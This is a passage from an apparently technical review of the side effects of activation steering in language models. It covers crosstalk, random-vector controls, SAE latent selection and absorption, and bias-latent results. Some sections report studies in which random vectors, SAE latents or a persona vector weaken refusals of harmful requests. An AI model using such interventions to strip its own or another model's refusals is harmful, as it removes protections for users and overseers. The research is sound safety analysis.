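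Length probably explains part of this, since concise and efficient answers were usually shorter and the judge may have favoured longer ones. But that would still be a side effect without an added vector. The experiment excludes the unusual interference that comes from pushing activations to values a prompt wouldn't produce, but it doesn't exclude crosstalk completely, because prompts can also activate features that interfere with each other. If steering towards concision reduced expertise no more than prompting for the same degree of concision, there would be little need to explain the loss by crosstalk.

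### Measuring the effects of steering on 67 behaviours

Ong and colleagues produced the broadest measurements of steering side effects discussed here. They chose 67 behaviours, from analogy use and humour to test writing and refusal strictness, and built a difference-of-means vector for each from about 50 pairs of prompts. The models were Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. Only 52, 52 and 47 vectors, respectively, reliably changed the behaviour they were built for and so counted as valid sources of side effects, but all 67 behaviours remained possible targets.

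The researchers added each vector near the middle of the model at five strengths, all within a range where the text stayed coherent. At each strength, they randomly sampled four answers to each of 96 prompts from six settings, including ambiguous requests, coding, emotional support and borderline-harmful questions. For 67 vectors, that makes about 128,000 generations per model. Another model, Gemma-4-31B, scored every answer on every behaviour, usually from 1 to 4.

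These scores fill a cross-effect matrix, with a row for each steered behaviour $i$ and a column for each measured behaviour $j$. For each prompt $p$, Ong and colleagues fitted a straight line to the 20 scores for behaviour $j$ as a function of steering strength. The entry is the average slope, which they then multiplied by the width $w_i$ of the range of strengths:

$$M_{ij} = \frac{1}{96}\sum_{p=1}^{96} \hat\beta_{ijp}, \qquad \Delta_{ij} = w_i M_{ij}.$$

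If the line for uncertainty disclosure rises from 2.1 at a strength of −0.02 to 2.4 at 0.02, the total change is 0.3 points and the slope is 7.5. An entry counted as a side effect if its average slope differed significantly from zero after correction for the thousands of comparisons.

Between 33% and 50% of pairs passed this test, or roughly 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. The median significant change was 0.20 to 0.25 points. The largest in Gemma-3-4B was 1.09 points, when steering towards clear explanations of policy made the model give more unrequested suggestions. Two halves of the prompts gave similar matrices, with rank correlations of 0.73 to 0.86.

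Random directions changed the scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the calibrated strength. This counts against both crosstalk between evenly spread directions and general damage from the size of the push, since either should also have shown up with random vectors. However, the test was very small and used a single random seed. The responses to steering were also nearly linear, whereas under both explanations they should rise sharply beyond some strength. Averaging over many prompts could hide such thresholds, though, and Ong and colleagues had already excluded strengths that made the text incoherent.

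### One pattern behind many side effects

A single pattern accounts for about 64% of the variance in each matrix. It runs from answers with more initiative, examples and step-by-step explanation to answers that are short and punchy. With all patterns counted and all targets on the same scale, the matrices have the equivalent of 4.6 to 4.9 independent dimensions, compared with 23 to 26 for shuffled versions.

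Thirty side effects of one vector therefore reflect a few broad patterns rather than 30 separate disturbances. For example, a vector that makes answers more elaborate will raise the scores for many behaviours that need a longer answer. Accidental overlap between unrelated features should produce many small, unrelated patterns, more like those in the shuffled matrices. But overlap that a model has learned because behaviours occur together could also produce a few broad patterns, so the result doesn't rule out every kind of crosstalk.

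The pattern doesn't appear to come from the judge scoring all 67 behaviours from the same text. On unsteered answers, the strongest pattern explained only 8.6% to 10.0% of the variance in its scores. Length alone doesn't explain the matrix either. A model of side effects based only on changes in length accounted for 11% to 19% of the variance, and the main pattern remained after Ong and colleagues statistically removed the direct relationship between length and score.

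Alternatively, the steering vectors themselves may share a component. Prompts that ask for a behaviour may call for fuller answers than prompts that suppress it, and this difference would enter many of the vectors. The low dimension of the matrix is consistent both with this and with later layers turning different perturbations into the same kind of elaboration. About half of the significant side effects lie mostly outside the main pattern and need another explanation.

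### Opposite effects in the two directions

Steering Gemma-3-4B towards thoroughness increased uncertainty disclosure, but steering it towards uncertainty disclosure reduced thoroughness. In 18% to 26% of the pairs with significant effects in both directions, the two effects had opposite signs, as here. All 39 such pairs in Gemma-3-4B passed a stricter test of both signs, as did 89 of the 90 testable pairs in Gemma-3-12B and 46 of 53 in Qwen2.5-7B.

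The cosine between $v_i$ and $v_j$ is the same in either order, so any rule that predicts side effects from cosine alone predicts the same effect of $i$ on $j$ as of $j$ on $i$. If the two effects have opposite signs, the rule must get at least one of them wrong. The same is true of any symmetric measure of similarity.

This refutes only the simplest form of crosstalk, in which the model reads each behaviour along the same direction that steers it. If the read directions are separate, crosstalk can reverse the sign of a side effect as well as change its size. For example, with the earlier steering directions, $v_1 = (1, 0)$ and $v_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$, if the model reads the first behaviour along $r_1 = (1, -1)$, steering the first behaviour still raises the second by 0.6 per unit of push. Steering the second now changes the first by $0.6 - 0.8 = -0.2$, so the two effects have opposite signs before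 any later layer has acted.

Later processing explains the asymmetry at least as easily. A model may need to say what is unknown to cover a subject fully, but one that starts by stressing its uncertainty may go on to say less. We can't tell from the signs alone which explanation is right.

Cosines were also poor general predictors of side effects. Ong and colleagues fitted the relationship between cosine and side effect with one behaviour left out at a time, then used the fit to predict that behaviour's row and column of the matrix. The ordinary cosine explained 6%, 1% and 19% of the variance in the three models. The best of several adjusted versions reached 23%, but the best adjustment differed between models, and one would need the measured matrix to choose it.

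Crosstalk may cause more than 23% of the side effects, because the cosine between two steering vectors can differ greatly from $r_j \cdot v_i$, and the same shift in a reading can have very different effects on a judge's score. Some behaviours are easier to move than others, and the identity of the target alone explained 34% to 49% of the variance in effect size.

Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026), in *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, also found asymmetric effects that overlap between subspaces alone predicted poorly. They studied five kinds of request that models refuse, such as those involving copyright or deception, and removed a two-dimensional subspace for one kind at a time. This often changed the model's preference for refusing other kinds almost as much as for the targeted kind. The strongest side effects mostly occurred when two subspaces overlapped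 and the removed one also lay close to the directions most related to the final choice between refusing and complying.

That suggests asymmetry can arise simply because some directions influence the output more than others. But Sharma and colleagues calculated the overlaps without the directions related to the final choice, while the subspaces they removed from the model still contained those directions. Their overlap measure therefore omitted part of what the intervention changed, which would weaken its predictions even if the full overlap mattered a great deal.

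### Forecasting effects through later layers

Ong and colleagues tried to predict side effects by estimating what happens to a vector over the next four or five layers. They collected between 1,288 and 2,039 unsteered answers per model and fitted two things to them. The first was a linear map $W$ from the activation at the steering layer to the activation at the later layer. The second was a probe $r_j$ for each behaviour, which predicted the judge's score from the later activation. The forecast is

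$$\hat M_{ij} = (W v_i) \cdot r_j .$$

The map carries the steering vector forward, and the probe measures how much of behaviour $j$ the result contains. The vector and the probe have different roles, so $\hat M_{ij}$ and $\hat M_{ji}$ can have opposite signs.

The table shows the average rank correlation between predicted and measured side effects for steered behaviours whose effects were held out. It covers the 37 to 46 targets with reliable probes.

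| Method | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine between steering vectors | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Steering vector and probe, without the map | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Steering vector and probe, with the map | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Actual change after steering, and probe | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.34 |

Replacing the second steering vector with a probe helped in the two Gemma models, as we'd expect if models read behaviours along different directions from those that steer them. Adding the map helped in all three models. In the formula at the start of this section, the version without the map roughly corresponds to the overlap term. The map adds an estimate of what the later layers compute, so the improvement from adding it is some evidence that later processing matters.

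The separation isn't clean, because the probe belongs to the later layer and the map may partly correct for differences in how the two layers represent the same feature. The map also learns from correlations in ordinary text. If thorough answers usually contain caveats, $W$ may connect thoroughness to caveats even if no layer computes one from the other. However, correlation alone doesn't seem to explain the map's performance, since a version based purely on covariance between the layers did much worse, at 0.08 to 0.19.

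Even when given the actual change after steering, the probes predicted side effects only moderately well. When Ong and colleagues refitted them to measured side effects, the correlation rose to between 0.65 and 0.70 for new steering vectors. The later activations therefore contain much more information about side effects than probes trained on ordinary text can extract.

To test predictions of a side effect's sign, the researchers looked at the tenth of cases with the largest predicted changes. The forecast was right in 68%, 78% and 71% of them, against 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. The plain cosine, which doesn't model the later layers, was right in 66%, 75% and 67% of its own largest predictions. On matched cases, the difference between the two methods was too small to distinguish from zero. The forecast has a clearer advantage in ranking the effects, and it can also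 cover behaviours that have no working steering vector. It was worse at finding the largest side effects than a list of the targets that usually move most, but making that list requires the measured matrix.

### Does cosine with the refusal direction predict refusals?

Ong and colleagues contradict Li and colleagues on one side effect, changes in refusal. Li and colleagues found that their vectors changed refusals largely in line with their overlap with the refusal direction. In the matrices of Ong and colleagues, cosine with the refusal direction had no positive correlation with the effect on refusal. The correlations were −0.22, −0.13 and −0.11, with 95% confidence intervals extending up to 0.06, 0.15 and 0.19.

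Qwen2.5-7B appears in both studies, so a difference between models can't be the whole explanation. The studies differ in almost every other respect.

| | Li and colleagues | Ong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Six, from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families | Three, from the Gemma and Qwen families |
| Vectors per model | 9, mostly for traits relevant to AI safety | 46 to 51, mostly for ordinary assistant behaviours |
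| Source of the vectors | Paired multiple-choice answers | Prompts that express or suppress a behaviour |
| Steering layer in Qwen2.5-7B | 19 of 28 | 13 of 28 |
| Prompts | Harmful requests, with or without wording that discourages refusal | Six settings, one of them borderline-harmful |
| Measure | Share of harmful answers | Average score for refusal strictness |
| Correlation in Qwen2.5-7B | −0.92 to −0.96 with harmful answers | −0.11 with refusal |

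The prompts probably explain much of the difference. Only 16 of the 96 prompts in the newer study were borderline-harmful, and some of those were benign. A vector could therefore greatly weaken refusals of dangerous requests while hardly changing an average taken mostly over coding, creative writing and customer support prompts.

The measures also differ in meaning. An answer could score highly for refusal strictness by adding heavy caveats without refusing. In Qwen2.5-7B, this score was strongly associated with the general pattern of longer, more elaborate answers, and that pattern could easily hide a weaker relationship between the score and the refusal direction. The refusal directions probably also differed. Li and colleagues selected theirs for its ability to control refusals in tests, while Ong and colleagues appear to have used their own steering vector for refusal strictness.

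The nine earlier vectors fall into two groups, which also tends to raise the correlation. Vectors for analogy use or code documentation probably have cosines closer together. If both studies had the same relationship between cosine and effect and the same amount of noise, but the cosines in the second were only a fifth as spread out, a correlation of 0.92 would fall to about 0.43. That is still well above 0.19, the top of the confidence interval for Qwen2.5-7B, so a narrower range of cosines alone is unlikely to explain the disagreement.

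The studies suggest that cosine with the refusal direction can predict how certain steering vectors affect responses to harmful requests, but that it isn't a reliable safety check for steering in general. A small cosine is especially weak evidence that a vector is safe. In Zhong and Li's experiment, the persona vector that nearly eliminated refusals had a cosine of only −0.18 with the refusal direction. They conclude that direct cancellation can't explain the effect, but this doesn't follow from the cosine alone, because the size of the overlap in the activations also depends on how strongly the vector is applied. At a cosine of −0.18, a vector ten times as long as the normal refusal component would subtract 1.8 times that component.

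To resolve the disagreement directly, one could steer Qwen2.5-7B with both sets of vectors, at layers 13 and 19, on the same harmful requests. If the cosine predicted refusals for the nine original vectors but not for the larger set, the earlier result would mostly reflect the choice of vectors. If it predicted refusals for both sets at layer 19 but for neither at layer 13, the layers between 13 and 19 would more likely explain the disagreement.

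## Damage from the size of the push rather than its direction

Adding a long enough vector to a model's activations can weaken refusals even if the vector is unrelated to refusal. During training, later layers only receive activations that earlier layers produce, so they may fail when steering pushes an activation far outside the range they were trained on. This could happen even in a model without superposition.

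### How a long vector weakens every reading

Part of the damage follows from geometry. In most current language models, each layer first rescales the residual stream to a standard length. Suppose an activation has length $L$, and we add a perpendicular vector of length $cL$. The new length is $L\sqrt{1+c^2}$, so after rescaling, the reading of every feature already present falls to

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+c^2}}$$

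of its previous value. At $c = 0.75$, every reading falls to 80%, regardless of the vector's direction.

A random vector also causes some crosstalk, because in 4,096 dimensions its typical overlap with any given feature is 1/64. The table compares the two effects by showing how a random vector changes a feature's reading in an activation made of 100 equally strong and nearly perpendicular features. Each feature has a reading of 0.1 after the activation is rescaled to length 1.

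| Length of the push, relative to the activation | Fall caused by rescaling | Typical shift caused by overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.003 | ±0.004 |
| 0.5 | 0.011 | ±0.007 |
| 0.75 | 0.020 | ±0.009 |
| 1 | 0.029 | ±0.011 |
| 2 | 0.055 | ±0.014 |

Overlap matters more when the push is small, and rescaling matters more when it is large. Reversing the vector reverses the shift caused by overlap but leaves the drop caused by rescaling unchanged. Steering with both $v$ and $-v$ and averaging the two effects would therefore cancel most of the crosstalk and keep most of the damage from the size of the push. The separation would be imperfect because thresholds in later layers can make crosstalk stronger in one direction than the other.

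### Comparing the push with normal activations

A steering strength of 8 means little unless we know how long the activations are. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) notes that activation length varies with depth and between model families, so a fixed strength can be negligible at one layer and overwhelming at another. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) adds that activation length grows with model size. Both papers therefore state strength as a fraction of the activation's length.

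Even this fraction can understate the relative size of the push, because much of an activation's length may come from an average component present on every input. If that component accounts for 90% of the squared length, the part that varies between inputs has a length of only about $0.32L$, and a push of $0.75L$ is more than twice as long.

The clearest measurements of activations leaving their normal range come from image generators. *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues, 2026) tested four SAE-based methods for erasing an object, such as a horse, from generated images. The methods find the object's latents and push strongly against them. At the median strength, between 44.7% and 100% of the steered activations had lengths outside the normal range. Normal lengths were around 100, and some steered activations reached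 about 1,000.

Many of the resulting images had visible defects, such as grey blobs. Cassano and colleagues then used the latents only to locate the object. They replaced the activations at that location with activations from elsewhere in the same image, so the model itself had produced every activation.

| Method | Steered activations of abnormal length | Images with defects after steering | Images with defects after replacement |
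|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 51.3% | 57.0% | 16.3% |
| SAEmnesia | 44.7% | 49.8% | 15.5% |
| G-SAE | 99.5% | 43.1% | 22.5% |
| SAE for SDXL Turbo | 100% | 61.0% | 8.0% |

An automated judge found defects in only 1% to 2% of images generated without any erasure. It probably missed many defects in images generated with steering. In a smaller comparison, human raters found defects in 90.7% of SAEmnesia's images, while the judge found them in 39.5%.

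Replacement erased the objects about as well as steering did, or better, so most of the defects were avoidable. But replacement changed both the direction and the size of the intervention, so the comparison can't show that abnormal length caused the defects. Length probably isn't the whole explanation either, because G-SAE produced abnormal lengths almost everywhere but had the fewest defects after steering.

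In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) rotated activations in seven language models to a chosen cosine with a concept direction, such as positive sentiment, and set their length independently. At a cosine of 0.7, the models predicted ordinary text best when activations were 1.2 times their original length, the largest increase tested. In the best case, a modest increase in length reduced perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by a factor of 1.8. If abnormal length were the main problem, keeping the original length should have been safest.

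An activation can therefore have a normal length and still be badly abnormal. If it starts perpendicular to the concept direction, turning it to a cosine of 0.7 shrinks its other components to 71% of their original size. Lengthening the turned activation by a factor of 1.2 brings them back to 86%. The next layer rescales its input, so the benefit must come from how the longer activation combines with what later layers add to it.

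Damage may also depend less on how far the activation moves than on whether it ends up somewhere unusual. *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) compared straight and curved steering paths in image generators, both fitted to images of hair ranging from straight to wavy. At higher strengths, the curved path still produced curly and coily hair, while the straight path produced defects.

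### Raising the strength of refusal latents

A strength sweep repeats an intervention at several strengths, which can show whether quality falls gradually or collapses beyond some point. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) found that the intended effect of steering levelled off as strength increased, while perplexity and repetition worsened sharply past the chosen setting.

*Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Brien, Majercak et al., 2024; presented at an ICML workshop in 2025) is an early example of this pattern. The researchers tried to make Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini refuse harmful requests more often. From the latents active during a single refusal, they chose the one that most reliably increased refusals and clamped it to 10 or 12 on every input.

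At a steering strength of 10, refusals of unsafe prompts in one test set rose from 58% to 91%, and at 12 they reached 96%. Refusals of safe prompts rose from 6% to 41% at 10 and 68% at 12. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 68.8% to 58.6% at 10 and 36.0% at 12. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it fell from 82.5% to 70.0% at 10 and 35.6% at 12.

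The steered model gave more wrong answers to the harmless benchmark questions, but O'Brien and colleagues found no case in which it refused one. On MMLU it chose option C far more often than any other, which suggests that it was often no longer responding properly to the question.

The way accuracy declined is consistent with damage from the size of the push. Raising the clamp value from 10 to 12, a 20% increase, more than tripled the accuracy loss on both benchmarks. But crosstalk between evenly spread features can also make accuracy collapse suddenly.

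Amplifying a latent for philosophy could lower benchmark scores even more than refusal steering did, and in one answer the steered model credited Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. Refusal steering also lowered MMLU accuracy in Llama 3.1 8B, from 68.0% to 59.1%. The philosophy result makes a general problem with strong steering a more likely explanation than O'Brien and colleagues' first suggestion, that refusal might be deeply entangled with general abilities. Steering with random vectors of the same length would test that explanation more directly, since they have no intended meaning.

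### Random directions and refusal

In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used random directions in this way to study refusal. They gave several chat models harmful requests that the models normally refused every time, and scaled the random vectors to a multiple of the average activation length. The share of harmful answers rose from zero to between 1% and 13%, depending on the model and the request.

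At the moderate lengths used for the main comparison, the average was 4.6% in Llama 3.1 8B and 3.8% in Qwen2.5-7B, with pushes of 0.75 and 0.5 times the average activation length, respectively. The models still mostly worked normally, and Llama lost less than 1% on MMLU. Incoherent answers counted as safe, so the increase came from usable harmful answers.

Directions from SAE latents, including many with harmless labels, had a similar effect of 4.6% in Llama. But the two figures aren't directly comparable, because Korznikov and colleagues added the latents at layer 19 and the random vectors at the middle layer, where steering was generally more effective. When they used the same layer and strength on a single request, latents produced harmful answers 1 to 4 percentage points more often than random vectors did. Some of a latent's effect therefore seems to depend on its direction.

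The 30 latents that weakened refusal most had an average cosine similarity of only 0.027 with a known refusal direction. Korznikov and colleagues take this as evidence that the effect doesn't come simply from alignment with refusal, and suggest that steering disrupts the processing that leads to a refusal. This is plausible, but the latents could still overlap with other directions that affect refusal.

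### Is refusal unusually fragile?

Random directions had almost no effect on the 67 behaviours that Ong and colleagues measured. Refusal may be more fragile than ordinary behaviours such as humour or concision, or Korznikov and colleagues may have used larger pushes. Both results could also hold for the same model, because the two studies measured such different things.

If 4.6% of answers to harmful requests moved the full three points on Ong and colleagues' scale, the average score on those requests would change by 0.14 points. But only a sixth of their prompts were borderline-harmful, so the average over all prompts would change by about 0.02 points. The smallest effect their study could reliably detect was 0.10 to 0.12 points.

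The study may also have missed damage that doesn't depend on the sign of the push. If a random vector weakens refusal equally at positive and negative strengths, the slope, the study's main measure, is zero. If the random control used the same measure, its near-zero result is good evidence against crosstalk that reverses when the vector is reversed, but weaker evidence against damage from the size of the push.

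The size of the pushes probably matters too. Ong and colleagues chose a range in which the text did not degenerate, whereas Korznikov and colleagues scaled random vectors to at least half the activation's length in their main comparison. *Angular Steering* (2025) rotates the activation within a plane. When both directions defining the plane were random, five of the six models showed little or no change, which seems at first to show that refusal can withstand random interventions.

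That intervention was far smaller, though. In 4,096 dimensions, only about 2% of an activation's length typically lies in a random plane. A rotation within the plane leaves everything else unchanged, so it can move the activation by at most about 4% of its length. The weak effect therefore doesn't rule out a larger effect from pushes of 50% or 75%.

Some evidence still suggests that refusal is relatively fragile. In Llama, the same length of push that produced harmful answers 4.6% of the time lowered MMLU accuracy by less than 1%. A small disturbance can turn a refusal into an answer, especially if the model was already close to answering, while most knowledge questions may have a clearer best option. The two measures aren't fully comparable, because the share of harmful answers started at zero and could only rise, whereas some MMLU answers change from wrong to right and offset changes in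 the other direction. A better test would apply the same random vectors to refusals and ordinary behaviours and count how many answers change.

### What a random control removes

Researchers often treat the effect of random vectors as a baseline and subtract it. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026), for example, compares each steering vector with five random vectors of the same length. If the steering vector has a much larger effect, its length probably doesn't explain the difference, and neither does crosstalk between evenly spread features.

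But subtracting the baseline can hide crosstalk as well as damage from size. In superposition, no direction is free of overlap with the features. When $n$ features are spread as evenly as possible through $m$ dimensions, which is the case where the bound given by Shi and colleagues is exact, every direction $v$ of length 1 satisfies

$$\sum_i (w_i \cdot v)^2 = \frac{n}{m}.$$

For the earlier example of 16,384 features in 2,304 dimensions, the total is 7.1 in every direction. If $v$ is the direction of one feature, that feature accounts for 1 and crosstalk with the others for 6.1. If $v$ is random, almost all of the 7.1 is spread across features the experimenter did not mean to change. A random vector therefore causes slightly more off-target crosstalk than the steering vector does, so subtracting the random vector's effect from the steering vector's would leave no crosstalk to detect.

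This applies to measures that ignore the direction of each change, such as the number of features that move or the loss of accuracy on a benchmark. It doesn't apply to the signed change in a single feature, because random vectors raise the feature's activation about as often as they lower it. Their average is therefore close to zero, and subtracting it leaves the steering vector's crosstalk in place. However, this crosstalk is no larger than the changes that individual random vectors cause, so a test of whether the steering vector stands out from the random ones would still classify it as noise.

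A weak random effect is also hard to interpret, because vectors of equal length can disturb a model by very different amounts. Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, measured this for four behaviours in three models. For each behaviour, they chose a next word that would signal it, such as "Great" for positive sentiment. They then estimated how sharply the model's loss on that word curves as the steering vector $v$ changes:

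$$H = \nabla_v^2\, \mathbb{E}_x\big[-\log p(y \mid x, v)\big].$$

Here $y$ is the chosen word and $x$ is the prompt. Small changes to the vector along a high-curvature direction can have large and irregular effects. The highest estimated curvature was 50 to 3,727 times the lowest, depending on the model, layer and behaviour.

An ordinary steering vector had between 1% and 5% of its squared length along the 15 most sensitive directions, compared with about 0.4% for a random vector in 4,096 dimensions. The steering vector could therefore disturb the model more than a random vector of equal length, for reasons unrelated to the meaning of the behaviour. An experimenter who subtracted the random vector's effect would then remove too little of the general damage and attribute the rest to the direction's meaning.

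Removing the sensitive part shortened the steering vectors by less than 3%, and their cosine similarity with the originals stayed above 0.974. But the shortened vectors produced the intended behaviour better in all 25 tests of longer answers. These tests did not measure side effects, but they show that length alone is a poor measure of how much a vector will disturb a model.

One could choose random vectors that match the steering vector's length along the sensitive directions. This would control for general damage more fairly, but subtracting these vectors' effect might remove even more crosstalk than an ordinary random control does. Later layers may be sensitive to a direction because many of the features they read overlap with it, in which case these random vectors would disturb many of the same features as the steering vector.

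## Side effects of choosing the wrong feature

Many steering experiments start from an SAE latent whose label matches the behaviour the experimenter wants to change. The label can be misleading, as with the "coffee" latent that responded to "coffin". Errors from SAE training are harder to spot, because they can give two latents overlapping decoder directions even when the model's own features are perpendicular.

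### How a latent can misrepresent the model

Researchers usually label a latent by looking for a pattern in the texts that activate it most strongly, but people find patterns easily. Shi and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment on BERT by Bolukbasi and colleagues, in which annotators read the sentences with the highest values along a direction. The annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for coordinates of the model's activations and 82% of the sets for random directions, but in only 14% of sets of randomly chosen sentences. A convincing label is therefore weak evidence that the model uses the direction. Even an accurate label describes only when the latent is active, not the effect of activating it.

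An SAE can also split one feature between several latents. Makelov and colleagues (reviewed by Shi and colleagues) showed that the training objective can reward this. Their artificial data came from two round clusters in 100 dimensions, so two latents should have been enough. But a randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents had a lower combined penalty for reconstruction error and latent activity than the best dictionary of two. In GPT-2 Small, they found a simple two-way distinction about word position spread over at least ten latents.

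If an experimenter steers only one of those ten latents, the intended effect will probably be weak. Increasing the steering strength to compensate also increases crosstalk and general damage. Steering more of the latents at once doesn't reliably solve the problem. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that adding more of the top-ranked latents didn't steadily improve steering under any ranking method it tested, apparently because some latents had little effect or the opposite effect.

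An SAE with fewer latents than the model has features can merge correlated features into one latent to reduce its reconstruction error. Suppose two features have perpendicular directions $w_1$ and $w_2$, and each has a value of 1 when present. The first occurs alone on 10% of tokens, and both occur together on another 10%. If the SAE has only one latent for the pair and no sparsity penalty, its best decoder direction is about $0.85\,w_1 + 0.53\,w_2$. An experimenter might well label this latent after the first feature, because that feature is present whenever the latent is active. Steering the latent by 8 would then also raise the second feature by 4.2.

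Merging isn't always an error, because a network may itself give correlated features overlapping directions, as Prieto and colleagues showed with "December" and "Christmas". Shi and colleagues point out that an SAE that reproduces this overlap describes the model correctly, even if it doesn't match a person's list of separate concepts.

### Absorption without superposition

Absorption occurs when a latent for a specific feature also represents a more general feature in some cases, in place of the general feature's own latent. Suppose a model represents "mentions a dog" and "mentions a poodle" along perpendicular unit vectors $w_1$ and $w_2$. Every poodle is a dog, so the activation is 0 when the text mentions no dog, $w_1$ when it mentions a dog but no poodle, and $w_1 + w_2$ when it mentions a poodle.

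Shi and colleagues present a family of SAEs, based on work by Chanin and colleagues, that all reconstruct these activations perfectly. The encoder directions $u$ and decoder directions $d$ are

$$u_1 = w_1 - \delta w_2, \quad u_2 = w_2, \quad d_1 = w_1, \quad d_2 = w_2 + \delta w_1,$$

where $\delta$ is between 0 and 1. At $\delta = 0$, each latent matches one feature. On a poodle token, the dog latent has the value $1 - \delta$ and the poodle latent has the value 1, so the reconstruction is

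$$(1-\delta)\,w_1 + (w_2 + \delta w_1) = w_1 + w_2 .$$

This is correct for every $\delta$, but the total latent activity falls from 2 to $2 - \delta$. Since training penalises activity, it favours $\delta = 1$. If poodles appear on 1% of tokens and other dogs on 4%, the average penalty falls from 0.06 to 0.05. At $\delta = 1$, the dog latent is inactive on poodles, and the poodle latent's decoder direction is $w_1 + w_2$. Many SAEs fix the length of their decoder directions, which would make the activity on poodle tokens 1.41 instead of 1. That is still less than 2, so training still favours $\delta = 1$. This argument compares only the SAEs in this family, so it doesn't prove that every trained SAE will end up this way.

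The poodle latent is the mixed latent described earlier, whose decoder direction has an overlap of 0.71 with the other latent's. Steering it raises the dog feature in proportion to the steering strength, and steering in the opposite direction lowers the dog feature. This would look like crosstalk to an experimenter, but the model has no superposition because its two features are perpendicular in a two-dimensional space.

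Checking the other latents of the same SAE wouldn't reveal the side effect. The poodle direction changes the dog latent's input by

$$u_1 \cdot d_2 = (w_1 - \delta w_2)\cdot(w_2 + \delta w_1) = \delta - \delta = 0 .$$

The SAE's "dog" activation would not change, although later layers would receive a stronger "dog" signal. To detect the increase, the experimenter would need to check the model's output or use a separately trained probe.

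Chanin and colleagues found an example in Gemma 2 2B. One latent detected words beginning with S well but did not activate on "short", where a latent specific to that word did. Setting the specific latent to zero lowered the model's score for the correct first letter, relative to the average for wrong letters, by more than 6. Zeroing any other latent changed this relative score by less than 0.5. The effect disappeared when the researchers removed the S probe's direction from the "short" latent, so that latent had been carrying the first-letter information.

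That latent had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the S probe, so a latent can contain an important part of another feature without overlapping much with that feature's probe. Across the dictionaries tested, the average absorption rate reached about 0.35 and rose with both width and sparsity. These rates come from a spelling task and depend on thresholds set by hand, so they may not apply to the latents people usually steer.

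### Social-bias latents in Claude 3 Sonnet

Anthropic's study of Claude 3 Sonnet, by Durmus and colleagues, was an early attempt to measure side effects systematically. It covered 29 latents, nine kinds of social bias, and questions about abortion and immigration. Besides the rise in age bias, it found large effects across political topics. For the effects the study reports in figures, the table gives the changes in percentage points as steering strength rose from −5 to 5.

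| Latent | Anti-abortion answers | Anti-immigration answers |
|---|---|---|
| Pro-life and anti-abortion stance | +50 | +21.6 |
| Left-wing political ideologies | −47 | about −25 |
| Political neutrality | +18 | +24 |
| Discrimination awareness | not given | −25 |
| Immigration | not given | +3.9 |

Some of these effects are less strange than the labels suggest. Steering towards political neutrality raised the share of anti-abortion answers from 32% to 50%, an even split. A model that usually leans one way has to give more of the opposite answers to become neutral, so this could be exactly what the latent should do. The immigration latent also has a narrower meaning than its short name suggests. *Evaluating Feature Steering* (Durmus et al., 2024) describes it in the appendix as responding to immigrants or foreigners taking jobs from native workers, so it isn't very surprising that it barely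 changed the model's general opinions on immigration.

The appendix also gives the best evidence on why the anti-abortion latent affected immigration answers. The researchers gave the unsteered model one of five written stances on abortion and then asked about immigration. Anti-immigration answers ranged from 16.3% under a generally pro-abortion-rights stance to 51.5% under a generally anti-abortion one, a difference of 35 points. The same two stances changed the anti-abortion answers by 70 points, from 12.8% to 83.0%. The effect on immigration answers was half the size of the effect on abortion answers, compared with 43% for the steered latent.

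The latent's side effect is roughly what we would expect if steering made the model answer like someone who opposes abortion. Opinions on abortion and immigration often go together in political writing, and the model could have learned this association whether or not its directions for the two subjects overlap. The match is only approximate, because a strongly pro-abortion-rights prompt produced 40.9% anti-immigration answers, more than the 34.2% from a prompt expressing mixed feelings. The study also estimated each answer's probability from only ten samples.

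There is no similar comparison with prompts for the rise in age bias. The "gender bias awareness" latent may represent stereotypes more broadly. Without steering, the model finished a sentence about a nurse using both "he" and "she". At a steering strength of 5, it used "she" and remarked that nursing was historically female-dominated. At 12, it started discussing men in elementary teaching. A latent that makes the model dwell on group stereotypes could well raise age bias too. A simple first test would be to check whether the gender latent overlaps with the two ageism latents among the 29, although because of absorption, an overlap wouldn't settle the question.

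The same kind of steering can also have different effects in different versions of a model. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* compares bias steering in pretrained and fine-tuned models. Steering suppressed stereotyped outputs in the pretrained models, as intended, but in the fine-tuned models it mainly suppressed unrelated outputs, which a single overall bias score can hide.

### What better selection improves

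If badly chosen latents cause many side effects, choosing better ones should reduce them. Researchers have made progress on selecting latents, but they have mostly measured whether steering produces the intended concept, not its side effects.

The usual benchmark is *AxBench* (2025), which tests steering on 500 concepts in Gemma 2 2B and 9B. A judge model rates each answer from 0 to 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any rating is zero. Shi and colleagues report average scores of 0.894 for prompting, 0.543 for a fine-tuning method that edits activations along a single direction, 0.239 for difference-of-means vectors and 0.165 for SAE latents.

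These scores don't directly measure off-target effects. A side effect lowers the score only if it makes the answer less fluent or less responsive to the instruction. A steered answer that also became more politically conservative, for example, could still get full marks.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argue that earlier work chose latents that detect a concept when it should have chosen latents that produce it. They multiplied each decoder direction by the model's output matrix to find the 20 tokens that it most directly promotes. A latent's input score is the share of its strongest activating tokens that are on this list. For the output score, they amplified the latent on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and measured the change in

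$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p ,$$

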